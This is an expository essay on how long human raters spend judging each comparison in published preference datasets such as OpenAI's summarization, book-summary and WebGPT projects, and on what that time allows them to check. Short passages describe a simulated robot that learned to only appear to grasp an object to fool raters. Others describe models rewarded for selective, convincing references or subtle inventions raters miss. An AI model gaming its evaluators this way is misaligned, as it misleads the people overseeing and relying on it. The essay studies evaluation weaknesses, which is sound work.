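# How long raters spend on each comparison in published human-feedback datasets

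## What counts as judging time, and how it can be known

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use human judgments to train their models and to rank finished ones. They usually collect these judgments as comparisons, in which a person looks at two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. This person is called a rater (many papers use labeler or annotator) and may be a contractor, a crowdworker on a task marketplace, a volunteer or a website visitor. A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, outputs and comparisons.

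A model in training produces far more output than people can read, so developers do not put a rater behind every answer. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a rater would prefer, and that model then does the scoring. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out a recipe of this kind for Atari games and simulated robots. Their reward model gives each of the two options a score r and turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

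P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, and the main model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. DeepMind (2017), in joint work with OpenAI, estimated that a person had to review only around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

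Contractors in those experiments read a description of one or two sentences and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips, each clip one to two seconds long. They answered the average query in three to five seconds, presumably including the time to watch. In their model, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people still make some mistakes however large the difference between the clips.

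Duration matters because the reward model learns only from raters' choices, and those choices can reflect only what raters noticed. If no rater catches a false date, the output isn't penalized for it, and the date may even help by making the answer look precise. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's blog post on the 2017 work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers added thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth. With text, raters often miss errors because they have too little time. Checking a claim, citation, calculation or program means establishing that it is correct, which usually takes longer than finding it plausible. The time a rater spent therefore limits how much checking they can have done.

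### Logged, reported and inferred time

Judging time is the time a rater spends on one comparison, including reading time unless a source lists that separately. Figures come from three kinds of evidence. Logged time is what the rating interface recorded for each item. Reported time is an average or range that researchers state in a paper. Inferred time is calculated from total hours, pay or the length of the text.

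Logged times are in general the most reliable, because anyone with the data can recompute the median, look at the spread and pick out a rater who rushed. A reported average may rest on a log or on somebody's impression, and readers often cannot tell which. Inferred times are the least reliable, since each depends on an assumption about wages, breaks or reading speed, but they are useful for testing the others. For example, the three to five seconds per comparison in the 2017 experiments is a reported time, and the same paper reports between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human labour per experiment. At three seconds each, 30 minutes allows 600 comparisons, and at five seconds each, 5 hours allows 3,600. Both fit the range of "several hundred to several thousand" comparisons, so the reported time is consistent with the reported hours.

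The ranking has exceptions, and the worst is a log in *STORIUM* (2020). Akoury, Wang and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate machine-written story passages. The workers rated single passages, but task time is recorded the same way for comparisons. The platform recorded an average of ten minutes per task, more than enough to read the passage and the story so far. But the gaps between submissions showed that workers were accepting several tasks at once, waiting a few minutes and submitting them in quick succession, so the clock ran on all of them together. Akoury and colleagues concluded that most workers had not read the context. *The Next Chapter* (2023), another story-generation project, also reports hoarding; one worker said that many people install browser plugins to do it.

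### What distorts the figures

Raw logs tend to overstate how long inattentive raters spend judging, because they include time when a tab is open but unattended. Commercial annotation tools try to correct this by subtracting idle time, but that can understate how long careful raters spend. In an example from Ango AI's *Idle Time Detection & Time Tracking*, a person works for 10 seconds, leaves the mouse still for 30 with the tab open, and works for another 10. The tool logs 25 seconds of work and 25 of idleness, because it counts only the first 5 seconds of stillness as work. Such a timer can't distinguish someone silently reading a long answer from someone who has left the desk. In newer documentation for the same product, iMerit's *Idle time detection and time tracking*, a change of tab can switch the timer to idle without any waiting period. Dataloop, a competing tool, likewise treats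 a tab as idle the moment it loses focus. Time a rater spends checking a date in a search engine would then not count as active.

The typical time a paper reports also depends on which average it uses. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that human response times are commonly right-skewed, with most short and a few very long. Suppose a rater makes nine comparisons in 60 seconds each and leaves a tenth open for 20 minutes during a break. The mean is 174 seconds and the median is 60. Removing the tenth as an outlier also brings the mean down to 60, but researchers choose the cutoff, and readers of a paper that gives only a mean may not know what it was. Researchers can also exclude very short times. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), which collected ratings of 1,056 stories, rejected every judgment that took less than 30 seconds. This is sensible quality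 control, but it means the remaining times can't show how common rushing was.

The time logged for a task may also cover more than the choice. MultiPref, a preference dataset with four raters per pair of outputs, has logged times, but each covers the overall choice, the strength of the preference, separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justifications. Kaufmann and colleagues tried to use these times to estimate how strongly raters felt, assuming that people decide faster when the preference is clear. They compared times only within one rater's work and among texts of similar length, because personal speed and text length both affect the time taken. The times did not help on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, where the version using them scored 47.2%, against 47.7% for a version that used random numbers instead and 52.6% for ordinary training without either.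 They suspect that the time spent on the extra annotation work obscured the time spent deciding, which is plausible but untested.

Total hours can also misstate judging time. In some projects raters write the prompts as well as judge the outputs, so dividing their hours by the number of comparisons counts the writing time as judging time. The opposite error occurs when raters read a text once for several comparisons, as in book summarization. The figure to quote there is amortised time, which is the judging time per comparison with the shared reading spread across all of them.

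Pay is the least reliable basis for inferring judging time, because researchers usually set it before anyone starts work. Akoury and colleagues paid $0.50 per rating, assuming that each rating would take two minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. Dividing the fee by the hourly wage therefore only recovers their two-minute assumption. The $0.28 per task in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* is likewise based on an advance estimate of 90 to 120 seconds.

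### Minimum reading time

Text length supports a somewhat firmer inference, since the words are there to be counted. The minimum reading time for one comparison is:

minimum reading time = (words in prompt + words in source + words in both outputs) / reading speed

The source is any document that the rater needs in order to judge, such as the article behind a summary. Often there is none, and the term is zero. Researchers have used similar sums to set fees. *Heteroglossia* (2020), which describes a system that asks crowdworkers for story ideas, estimated working time from the length of the story and a reading speed of 200 to 300 words a minute, then added five to six minutes for writing.

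The standard source for reading speed is a review by Marc Brysbaert of Ghent University. Warren (2019) summarised the preprint for the British Psychological Society in *Most comprehensive review to date finds the average person’s reading speed ...*. Brysbaert pooled 190 studies from 1901 to 2019, with 17,887 participants aged 17 to 60 who were reading for pleasure or comprehension. They averaged 238 words a minute, well below the often-quoted 300. According to the website Education Progress, 238 is Brysbaert's average for English non-fiction, most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and fiction goes slightly faster because its words are shorter. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* reports 252 words a minute in a separate group of adults, which is close to Brysbaert's average.

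Reading speed varies with the reader and the purpose. According to Warren, the studies with very short passages ranged from just over 100 words a minute to nearly 400, while longer texts gave results nearer the average. *The Myth of Normal Reading*, a critique of the idea that there is one ordinary way to read, gives different average rates for different established reading tests, such as about 212 words a minute on the Michigan test and about 300 on the Chapman-Cook. The "minimum" is the time an average adult needs to read everything once, so many people can finish sooner without skipping anything. Using 300 words a minute cuts every result by about a fifth, and using 175 raises it by more than a third.

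### A worked example

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides a good test of the formula because the researchers logged each rater's times and published the lengths of the texts. Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments each compared 60 pairs of short stories, shown side by side. For every pair they made six choices: one on each of five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and one overall. They could also leave a comment, and did so in 112 of the 420 comparisons. Each rater received a flat $100.

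The models had instructions to write 500 words, and two stories of exactly that length would take 252 seconds at 238 words a minute. The real stories ran slightly longer, so that an average pair held about 1,068 words:

1,068 words / 238 words a minute = 4.49 minutes, or about 269 seconds

The premise, which raters saw above the stories, adds at most another 15 seconds or so.

The median time across all raters and pairs was 5.2 minutes, or 312 seconds. Subtracting the 269 seconds it takes to read both stories once at an ordinary pace leaves 43 seconds for six choices, about seven seconds each. A typical rater in this study therefore had time to read both stories once and answer the questions, but little time to reread. Individual raters' medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, so the slowest rater had about two and a half minutes per pair beyond the reading time.

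The fastest rater's time is harder to explain. Reading 1,068 words in 108 seconds requires a speed of about 590 words a minute and leaves no time for the six choices. At 300 words a minute the stories take 214 seconds, and at 400, roughly the top of the range in Brysbaert's review, they take 160. This rater's mean was 131 seconds, which implies about 490 words a minute. Either the rater read a typical pair at more than twice the normal speed, or did not read all of the text.

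The researchers noticed the outlier and kept the data. They explained that the rater was an English major and professional reader whose pace stayed steady throughout, and that dropping this person's votes moved the results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, less than dropping some slower raters did. The explanation may be right, but neither the steady pace nor the small shift can distinguish a skilled reader from a habitual skimmer, who would also keep a steady pace. The small shift is especially weak evidence, because removing a rater who chose at random could also produce one. Raters chose the story from the newer, "reasoning" type of model 55.2% of the time overall. If one of the seven had chosen at random, removing that person would raise the figure to about 56.1%, a shift of 0.9 points, which is well within the range that reassured the researchers. Comparing this rater's choices with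 the other raters' would not help either, because two raters chose the same output in only 51.9% of comparisons for overall preference, and chance alone gives 50%.

The flat fee again shows that pay is a poor guide to judging time. If we assume a wage of $15 an hour, $100 for 60 pairs implies 400 seconds per pair. But the fastest rater had a logged mean of 131 seconds, and so earned about $46 an hour, not counting the training session.

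A time far below the formula's minimum is good evidence that the rater read unusually fast or skipped text, but a time above it, such as the ten minutes recorded for the *STORIUM* workers, does not prove careful reading. Some researchers try to address this by making raters wait. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), 377 Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of model answers, and the interface blocked submission for the first 20 seconds to make sure they read thoroughly. Twenty seconds is enough to read about 80 words at normal speed, and a worker can spend it looking at something else. *Heteroglossia* used a 30-second lock and also required workers to scroll to the end of the story, which they could do without reading it. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* required workers to write down the name of the first character mentioned in the story. They had to at least look at the text to do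 this, but could usually find the name near the beginning.

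## Comparing summaries of Reddit posts and book passages

Summaries are easier to check than most language model outputs. Everything in a good summary is also in the source, so a rater with the source and enough time to read it can find any mistake. OpenAI collected comparisons of summaries in two projects, first on Reddit posts and then on whole books, and many of the same raters worked on both. It published separate times for reading and choosing in the book project, but only a rough total of hours for the Reddit project.

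### The Reddit task

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers dropped posts longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or about 380 English words, and aimed for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, or about 36 words.

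Before seeing the post, raters read the summaries and wrote a "naive interpretation" of each one, a note on what they took it to mean. This brought out ambiguities that are hard to notice once the reader knows the story. The notes could be very short, such as "Was the accident caused by driving fast" and "Unclear what happened" in one published record about a car accident. Raters then judged the two summaries against the post on a 9-point scale, from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was. The instructions listed six qualities, starting with essence, clarity and accuracy, and gave more weight to those higher on the list.

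In an earlier project, OpenAI found that its raters often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. This time it hired about 80 contractors and supervised them closely. They went through paid training, asked questions in a shared chat room, and sometimes discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry.

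Raters had another reason to work quickly, because after training, Stiennon and colleagues kept only those who met a minimum threshold for speed as well as for agreement with the researchers. They later fired the weakest performers. Unlike the 30-second cutoff in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, which removed judgments that were too fast, the speed threshold removed raters who were too slow, possibly including some who were slow because they checked every detail. The researchers did not publish the threshold, so it is hard to say how much pressure it created.

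### Inferring a time from "thousands of labeler hours"

OpenAI must have measured speed in some way to apply a threshold, but it did not release the time spent on each comparison. The documentation for the dataset, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), shows an example record with the rater's code, the batch, the choice, the confidence and the two notes, but no field for time. A later reproduction, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), provides no human rating times either, because it used GPT-3.5 instead of human raters to judge its summaries.

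That leaves one sentence in which Stiennon and colleagues mention that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". The dataset has 64,832 comparisons. "Thousands" could mean anything from 2,000 to about 9,000, since most people would describe a much larger total as tens of thousands. Dividing gives:

2,000 hours × 60 / 64,832 = 1.9 minutes per comparison

9,000 hours × 60 / 64,832 = 8.3 minutes per comparison

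The hours and the comparisons seem to cover the same work. Stiennon and colleagues list how many judgments of each kind they used for their final reward model, and these total 64,709, almost exactly the size of the released dataset.

Both results probably overstate judging time, because the hours may include much besides judging. Raters were paid for training, and perhaps also for time in the chat room, the researchers' office hours and the video calls. They also wrote the naive interpretations, and the website had space for explaining a decision or raising a concern about the question. If each of the 80 contractors spent five hours on training and meetings, the total would be 400 hours, or 22 seconds per comparison. Subtracting this would lower the bottom estimate from 111 seconds to 89 and the top estimate from 500 seconds to 478.

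The minimum reading time helps narrow the range. Stiennon and colleagues printed one randomly drawn comparison, about a post by a vet's assistant whose dogs have fleas. The post has 277 words including its title, and each of the two summaries has 33. Reading all 343 words at 238 words a minute takes 86 seconds. An average of 111 seconds per comparison would leave 25 seconds for writing two interpretations and making a choice, and an average of 89 would leave 3 seconds. Either the total was well above 2,000 hours or raters routinely skimmed. An average of 500 seconds would be enough to read everything once and then reread the post five times.

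One careful reading is enough to find the mistakes in this example. According to the post, a drug called Comfortis is the only thing that has worked. The first summary lists it among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to, and the second opens by saying that nothing has worked. A rater who noticed both errors would still have had to decide which was worse.

### How often raters agreed

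Without logged times, the best evidence on whether raters had enough time is how consistently they chose. An agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. Stiennon and colleagues left out cases where either person was indifferent, so choosing at random would give an agreement rate of 50%.

On one subset of pairs, where both summaries came from the same small model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points) and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). Given these errors, the two rates are about the same. Across the training set, two raters agreed 72% of the time. Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest pairs.

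Combining several raters' choices helped. Where enough people had judged the same pair, taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A simple model suggests why. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each person finds it with probability p, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

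p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72, which gives p ≈ 0.83

If three people are each right with probability p = 0.83, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%. If researchers are also right 83% of the time, that majority should agree with a researcher in about 78% of comparisons, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues found. On these assumptions, about one choice in six is wrong, and much of the disagreement comes from individual mistakes that cancel out when more people judge the same pair. The assumptions are generous, since some pairs are harder than others and many may have no right answer. Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the noise to the comparisons being difficult and subjective.

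Collecting three judgments per comparison takes three times as long as collecting one. The researchers usually collected only one, preferring more comparisons to more reliable ones. They also report that agreement among researchers reached about 95% in cases they had discussed. Discussion takes time and probably exposes details that one person missed, but people can also agree because one person persuades another, so the increase doesn't measure the value of extra time alone.

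Agreement has a more basic weakness as evidence of checking, because raters who overlook the same error will agree. A vote for an inaccurate summary also doesn't prove that the rater missed the inaccuracy. In a deliberately difficult example, a woman planning her wedding is anxious that trying on dresses in front of her future mother-in-law will make her cry about her absent mother. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses, though she never quite says so. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the post, mentioning only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The instructions rank capturing the essence of the post above accuracy, so either choice is defensible.

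Other results suggest that raters read closely. Stiennon and colleagues had some raters make small edits that improved a summary, then asked others to compare the two versions. These raters preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The researchers also had raters score summaries of news articles, and were surprised that raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the summary supplied with it. From 143 of these judgments, they examined the 20 in which the scores differed by at least three points on a 7-point scale. In 10 of the 20, the supplied summary contained information that was not in the article. The raters appear to have noticed this and lowered their scores, which they could do only by comparing the summary with the article. But because the researchers examined only judgments with large gaps, their results can't be used to estimate how many unsupported claims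 raters missed.

### Reading once for three comparisons

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) applied the same method to books, mostly novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, which is about seven hours of reading at 238 words a minute. Having a rater read a whole book for every comparison would have been too expensive, so the researchers cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, or 450 words, and a model summarized each passage. The model then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated this until a single summary of the book remained, typically after four rounds. At each level, raters compared summaries of the same short input.

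Wu and colleagues collected detailed timing information and published estimates from it, though not the individual times or their spread. The figures are therefore reported times, with a log behind them. For the original passages, they estimate 2.5 minutes to read the passage and 1.5 minutes for each comparison. A rater who made one comparison per passage would need 4 minutes, most of it spent reading. Wu and colleagues typically asked for three comparisons per passage, which spreads the reading across all three:

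amortised time = reading time / comparisons per reading + time per comparison

2.5 / 3 + 1.5 = 2.3 minutes

These times are long enough for attentive reading. A rater who covers 450 words in 2.5 minutes reads 180 words a minute, which is slower than average. Passage summaries could have up to 128 tokens, so two of them contain at most about 190 words, which take 48 seconds to read. This leaves around 40 seconds of the 1.5 minutes to look back at the passage and decide.

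In practice, raters took 1.8 minutes per comparison, less than the formula predicts. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the three comparisons usually involved only three summaries, paired in every possible way. A rater therefore had three summaries to read instead of six. If each summary has the maximum length of 96 words, reading three fewer saves about 73 seconds per set, or 0.4 minutes per comparison, which accounts for most of the difference.

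Overlapping pairs also provide slightly less information. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, a consistent rater must prefer A to C, so the third comparison adds nothing. Three unrelated comparisons can provide 3 bits of information, but three consistent comparisons among the same three summaries only identify one of six rankings, which provides log₂(6), or about 2.58 bits. This calculation leaves out shared errors, since a rater who misreads the passage may get all three comparisons wrong.

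In the same appendix, Wu and colleagues write that a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes in total, or 3.3 to 5 minutes each. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since three comparisons at 1.8 minutes each would take only 5.4 minutes. The paper does not explain the difference.

| What the figure covers | Minutes per comparison |
|---|---|
| Comparing, with the passage already read | 1.5 |
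| One comparison per passage, including reading | 4.0 |
| Three comparisons per passage, expected | 2.3 |
| Three comparisons per passage, observed | 1.8 |
| Three comparisons in 10 to 15 minutes | 3.3 to 5.0 |

The difference may arise because the longer figure covers every level of the process. The figure comes right after a remark that similar results hold at all levels, and inputs above the first level could be much longer. Thirteen summaries of 128 tokens each make about 1,250 words, which take more than five minutes to read. Three comparisons at 1.5 minutes each would bring the total to nearly ten minutes. Raters also sometimes scored each summary from 1 to 7 on several criteria, and the longer figure may include that time.

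Another calculation by Wu and colleagues supports the longer figure as the length of a typical task. They estimate that reading and summarizing a whole book, which took over 13 hours, takes more than 50 times as long as a single task in their step-by-step process. Thirteen hours divided by 50 is 15.6 minutes, just above the 10-to-15-minute range. Using the 6.5 minutes needed to read and summarize one passage would have given a ratio of 120. The 1.8 minutes is therefore best quoted only for comparisons of passage summaries, three at a time, not as the average for the whole project.

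The passage times also help narrow the Reddit estimate, since the two projects shared many raters and a similar procedure. A Reddit post was somewhat shorter than a book passage and its summaries were much shorter, but raters also had to write the naive interpretations. If these differences roughly cancel out, a Reddit comparison took about 4 minutes, and 64,832 of them would take about 4,300 hours. That total fits "thousands of labeler hours", and 4 minutes is near the middle of the range from 1.9 to 8.3 minutes. The 4-minute figure is an inference, and a rater who judged several pairs from one Reddit post would have needed less time for each.

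### Judging a summary without reading the book

Wu and colleagues asked raters to judge each summary only against the text the model had received. In the first round, this was a passage of the book. In every later round, it was a set of model-written summaries, which raters treated as the truth. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents this as an advantage because raters can evaluate a summary far more quickly than if they had to read the source.

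According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the model reduced *Romeo and Juliet* from 25,433 words to 5,809, then to 692, and finally to a 116-word summary. Under the same rules, a rater comparing two final summaries would judge them against the 692-word version, which is less than 3% of the length of the play. Reading that version takes about three minutes, compared with an hour and three quarters for the play. The rater could detect when a summary contradicted the 692-word version but could not detect mistakes in that version itself.

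Such mistakes can enter in the first round, even when the rater reads the whole passage. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he wanted "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues cite this as a general weakness of their method. Some raters had a little more context than the model because they worked through the opening passages of a book in order, but a rater who saw only this passage could reasonably accept the model's summary. In the next round, a summary that correctly mentioned a dance would then look wrong beside one that repeated the error.

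To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 and assigned two raters to read each one. Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to write their own summary, then scored the models' summaries from 1 to 7. These scores were significantly lower than the scores for any single step of the process. The researchers attribute this to errors that accumulate from round to round, which raters who see one step at a time cannot observe. Slightly over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. The raters who had read the books agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better.

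Readers most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with other people's actions. One summary of the novel *In an Instant* has a character named Vance searching for "his brother Oz", but in the book Oz is the narrator's brother and Vance is her sister's boyfriend. Someone who hadn't read the novel would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Those who had read it gave this summary an average of 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy but 3 for coherence. Another reader noticed that a summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel included characters from the original trilogy who never appear in the prequel. The model had apparently drawn them from its training data.

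Checking summaries of whole books is still slow when a rater reads the book once and judges many summaries. The researchers' largest models produced 15 summaries of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*. If one person read a book in 12 hours and scored 15 summaries of it, the reading alone would take 48 minutes per summary. The equivalent for passages is 50 seconds per comparison.

The step-by-step method is a good substitute only if the parts of a book can be judged separately. It may work reasonably well for a plain sequence of events. Wu and colleagues doubt that it works for a mystery, where a detail can become important only hundreds of pages later, or for a slow build-up of love or resentment, where each sign is too minor to appear in a chapter summary. More time per comparison would not solve this, because the missing information is not in the text the rater receives, but access to the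 book might. The researchers considered letting raters consult the original when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, and thought this might have limited the build-up of errors. They decided against it because their models could take in only a limited amount of text, and it would have complicated their software and made the raters' task somewhat harder.

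## WebGPT: ten minutes to compare two answers with sources

For OpenAI's WebGPT project, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to search the web, copy extracts from pages and write a paragraph-length answer that cited them. The extracts gave raters something to check the answer against, since an answer to an open question, unlike a summary, has no single source. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

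Comparing two such answers took around 10 minutes on average. The project also needed demonstrations, in which a contractor researched a question in the same browser and wrote the answer, and these took around 15 minutes. Both are reported times. For the 21,548 comparisons they imply:

21,548 × 10 / 60 = 3,591 hours

That is somewhat less than the 4,300 hours estimated for the Reddit summaries, for a third as many comparisons.

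OpenAI hired 56 contractors for the two tasks and again paid them by the hour. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. Five of them supplied about half of the data. The 6,209 demonstrations add about 1,550 hours to the total, so if those five also worked half of the hours, each spent more than 500 hours on the work. The ten-minute average therefore reflects a few very practised contractors more than a typical newcomer.

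### The seven steps

The full procedure for a comparison was:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered. A flag ends the comparison.
2. Read the first answer and its references, which are the extracts the model copied.
3. Rate how trustworthy each source is, if the answer relies on it.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well it is supported and whether it is relevant.
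5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on separate points, including unsupported information and coherence.
7. Choose the more useful answer overall, on a 5-point scale with a neutral middle.

For the last step, the most important criterion in the instructions was whether an answer contained unsupported information, followed by whether it addressed the core question.

Ten minutes is enough for this, though not generous. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, measured the best WebGPT model's answers to 271 test questions. An average answer had 160 words and its references had 388. The minimum reading time for two answers with their references is:

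2 × (160 + 388) / 238 = 4.6 minutes

This leaves 5.4 minutes. The two answers together have about 13 sentences, so a rater who spent all of that time checking claims would have 24 seconds per sentence, enough to find the matching line in a short extract. The compared answers came from many versions of the model and were probably a little shorter. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an average of 169 tokens per answer, or roughly 125 words, which lowers the reading time to 4.3 minutes. Reading the answers alone would take little more than a minute, so an average of ten minutes suggests that raters usually looked at the references.

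### What the average hides

Raters did not have to follow the whole procedure every time. For most of the project, every step was compulsory in only 10% of comparisons. In the other 90%, only the final rating was, and raters could skip the rest. Nakano and colleagues give one average for both kinds, which satisfies:

0.1 × (time with all steps compulsory) + 0.9 × (time with only the final rating compulsory) = 10 minutes

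If a comparison with every step took 20 minutes, the others averaged 8.9 minutes, or 7.8 if it took 30. The full procedure could have taken an hour before the average for the others fell below the minimum reading time. It would therefore be wrong to cite ten minutes as the time needed to mark every claim in two answers. Towards the end of the project, the researchers dropped the question flags, which they thought raters were overusing, and required ratings for unsupported information and coherence in every comparison.

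Outsiders can't separate the two kinds of comparison in the public dataset. It gives the question, extracts, answers and final scores for 19,578 comparisons, but not the time taken, the rater or the marks on individual claims. The researchers also asked their contractors in a survey whether they had found any shortcuts, but published the satisfaction ratings and not the answers about shortcuts.

The reward model learned only from the final rating, however long the rater took. The researchers merged "much better" with "better", so each comparison produced one of three labels (A, B or equal). They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other judgments, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The extra steps may still have been worthwhile if marking claims led raters to make better choices. The 10% rule made it possible to test this by checking whether raters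 agreed more often when every step was compulsory, but Nakano and colleagues report no such test.

The WebGPT paper acknowledges the conventional view that rating tasks should be quick and repeatable. It calls splitting the comparison into much simpler tasks a promising direction for research, but does not expect this to be easy. The difficulty seems to be that, although one person could check a single claim against a single extract, someone would still have to read both answers in full to decide which was more useful.

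Shorter comparisons would also have helped little. Halving the judging time would have allowed twice as many comparisons, but doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8%. That gain could have disappeared if hurried raters had made even slightly more mistakes.

### Agreement

Raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. This is almost the same as the 72% for two raters in the Reddit project, despite the much longer judging time, but the two projects treated ties differently. Stiennon and colleagues left them out, while Nakano and colleagues counted a neutral rating paired with a decided one as half an agreement. Suppose that this happened in a fifth of cases and that both raters made a choice in the rest:

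0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × a = 0.73, which gives a ≈ 0.79

On that assumption, raters who both made a choice agreed 79% of the time. The figure could be higher or lower, depending on the real share of neutral ratings. The tasks also differ too much to show what the extra minutes achieved, because raters of long answers have more qualities to weigh.

### Supported is not the same as true

Ten minutes was enough largely because raters did not have to find out whether each claim was true. They had to decide only whether it was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues thought that independent research would make the task difficult and subjective, whereas comparing a claim with an extract is easier and gives more consistent results.

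A supported claim can still be false if the source is mistaken, out of date or quoted out of context. True claims can also lack support. In one answer that Chen and colleagues examined, a model correctly wrote that people can buy shares from a broker or an online platform, but none of the documents it had used mentioned this. Chen and colleagues counted the sentence as unsupported, while a WebGPT rater could have accepted it as common knowledge. Under the same rule, a rater could also accept a popular misconception that they shared.

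Rating the trustworthiness of sources gives some protection against unreliable references, but not selective ones. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even when the wider evidence contradicts them. A rater who sees only the extracts the model chose cannot know what it left out.

For one evaluation, OpenAI did ask raters to check whether answers were true. It compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers, which usually have no citations, so it removed the references from WebGPT's answers too. OpenAI hired new contractors and, in a much shorter set of instructions, told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them and warned them that answers might contain subtle errors or made-up claims. These raters preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. The paper doesn't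 separately report how long they took. The 15 minutes for a demonstration gives a rough idea of how long thorough research might take, since the contractor also had to research one question on the web, although that figure includes writing the answer.

Nakano and colleagues trusted this evaluation less than the one with references, in which raters preferred the model's answers to the human demonstrations 56% of the time. One reason was that checking facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Raters were told to check facts, but that does not show whether they did or how long they spent on it.

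### Were the supported answers true?

In a later study, Chen and colleagues hired Mechanical Turk workers to check each sentence of 100 WebGPT answers against WebGPT's own references, with three workers per answer. The majority judged 95% of the sentences supported, 2% partly supported and 3% unsupported. For GPT-3.5, a later model without WebGPT's training, 85% were supported when it used the same references.

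The workers were much less consistent about which sentences were unsupported. When Chen and colleagues tested one worker's marks against another's, the accuracy was 93.1%, lower than the 94.9% that marking every sentence as supported would have scored. The F1 score for flagging unsupported sentences was only 49.9 out of 100, meaning that about half of the sentences one worker flagged were also flagged by another. Even the easier question of support is hard to judge reliably when unsupported sentences are rare.

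Some failures were also subtle. Of the 17 unsupported WebGPT sentences, 7 combined information from the references incorrectly. In one, the answer reversed the source's statement that explosions produce larger P waves (a kind of seismic wave) than earthquakes do. A rater who looked only for familiar words in the extract would probably accept the answer. Nakano and colleagues likewise found that their raters struggled to spot subtle inventions, and so did not directly test whether WebGPT produced fewer of them than GPT-3.

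None of these figures measures truth. The clearest evidence that support and truth differ comes from GopherCite, a similar DeepMind system that backs up each answer with a quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) told raters to use only the information on the screen and not to search the web. Raters found 59.3% of the system's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, both supported and plausible. Other raters, who saw the same answers beside a list of trusted correct ones, found only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers must therefore have been rated supported and plausible but not truthful.

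Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and the raters accepted the answer as supported. Under their instructions, they should not have accepted an answer they knew to be false, and their comments suggest they knew this one was. More time would not have prevented this kind of mistake. Menick and colleagues point out that if there is no page stating that Red Bull cannot give people wings, a model that must quote a source has little to support the correct answer.

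WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Part of the difference may come from how the two projects ran the test. Nakano and colleagues cut the answers to 50 tokens, which left about 3% of them empty, and counted the empty ones as true. One false answer, based on a poor source, was that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought. The questions are deliberately difficult, so neither project's error rate applies to ordinary ELI5 questions.

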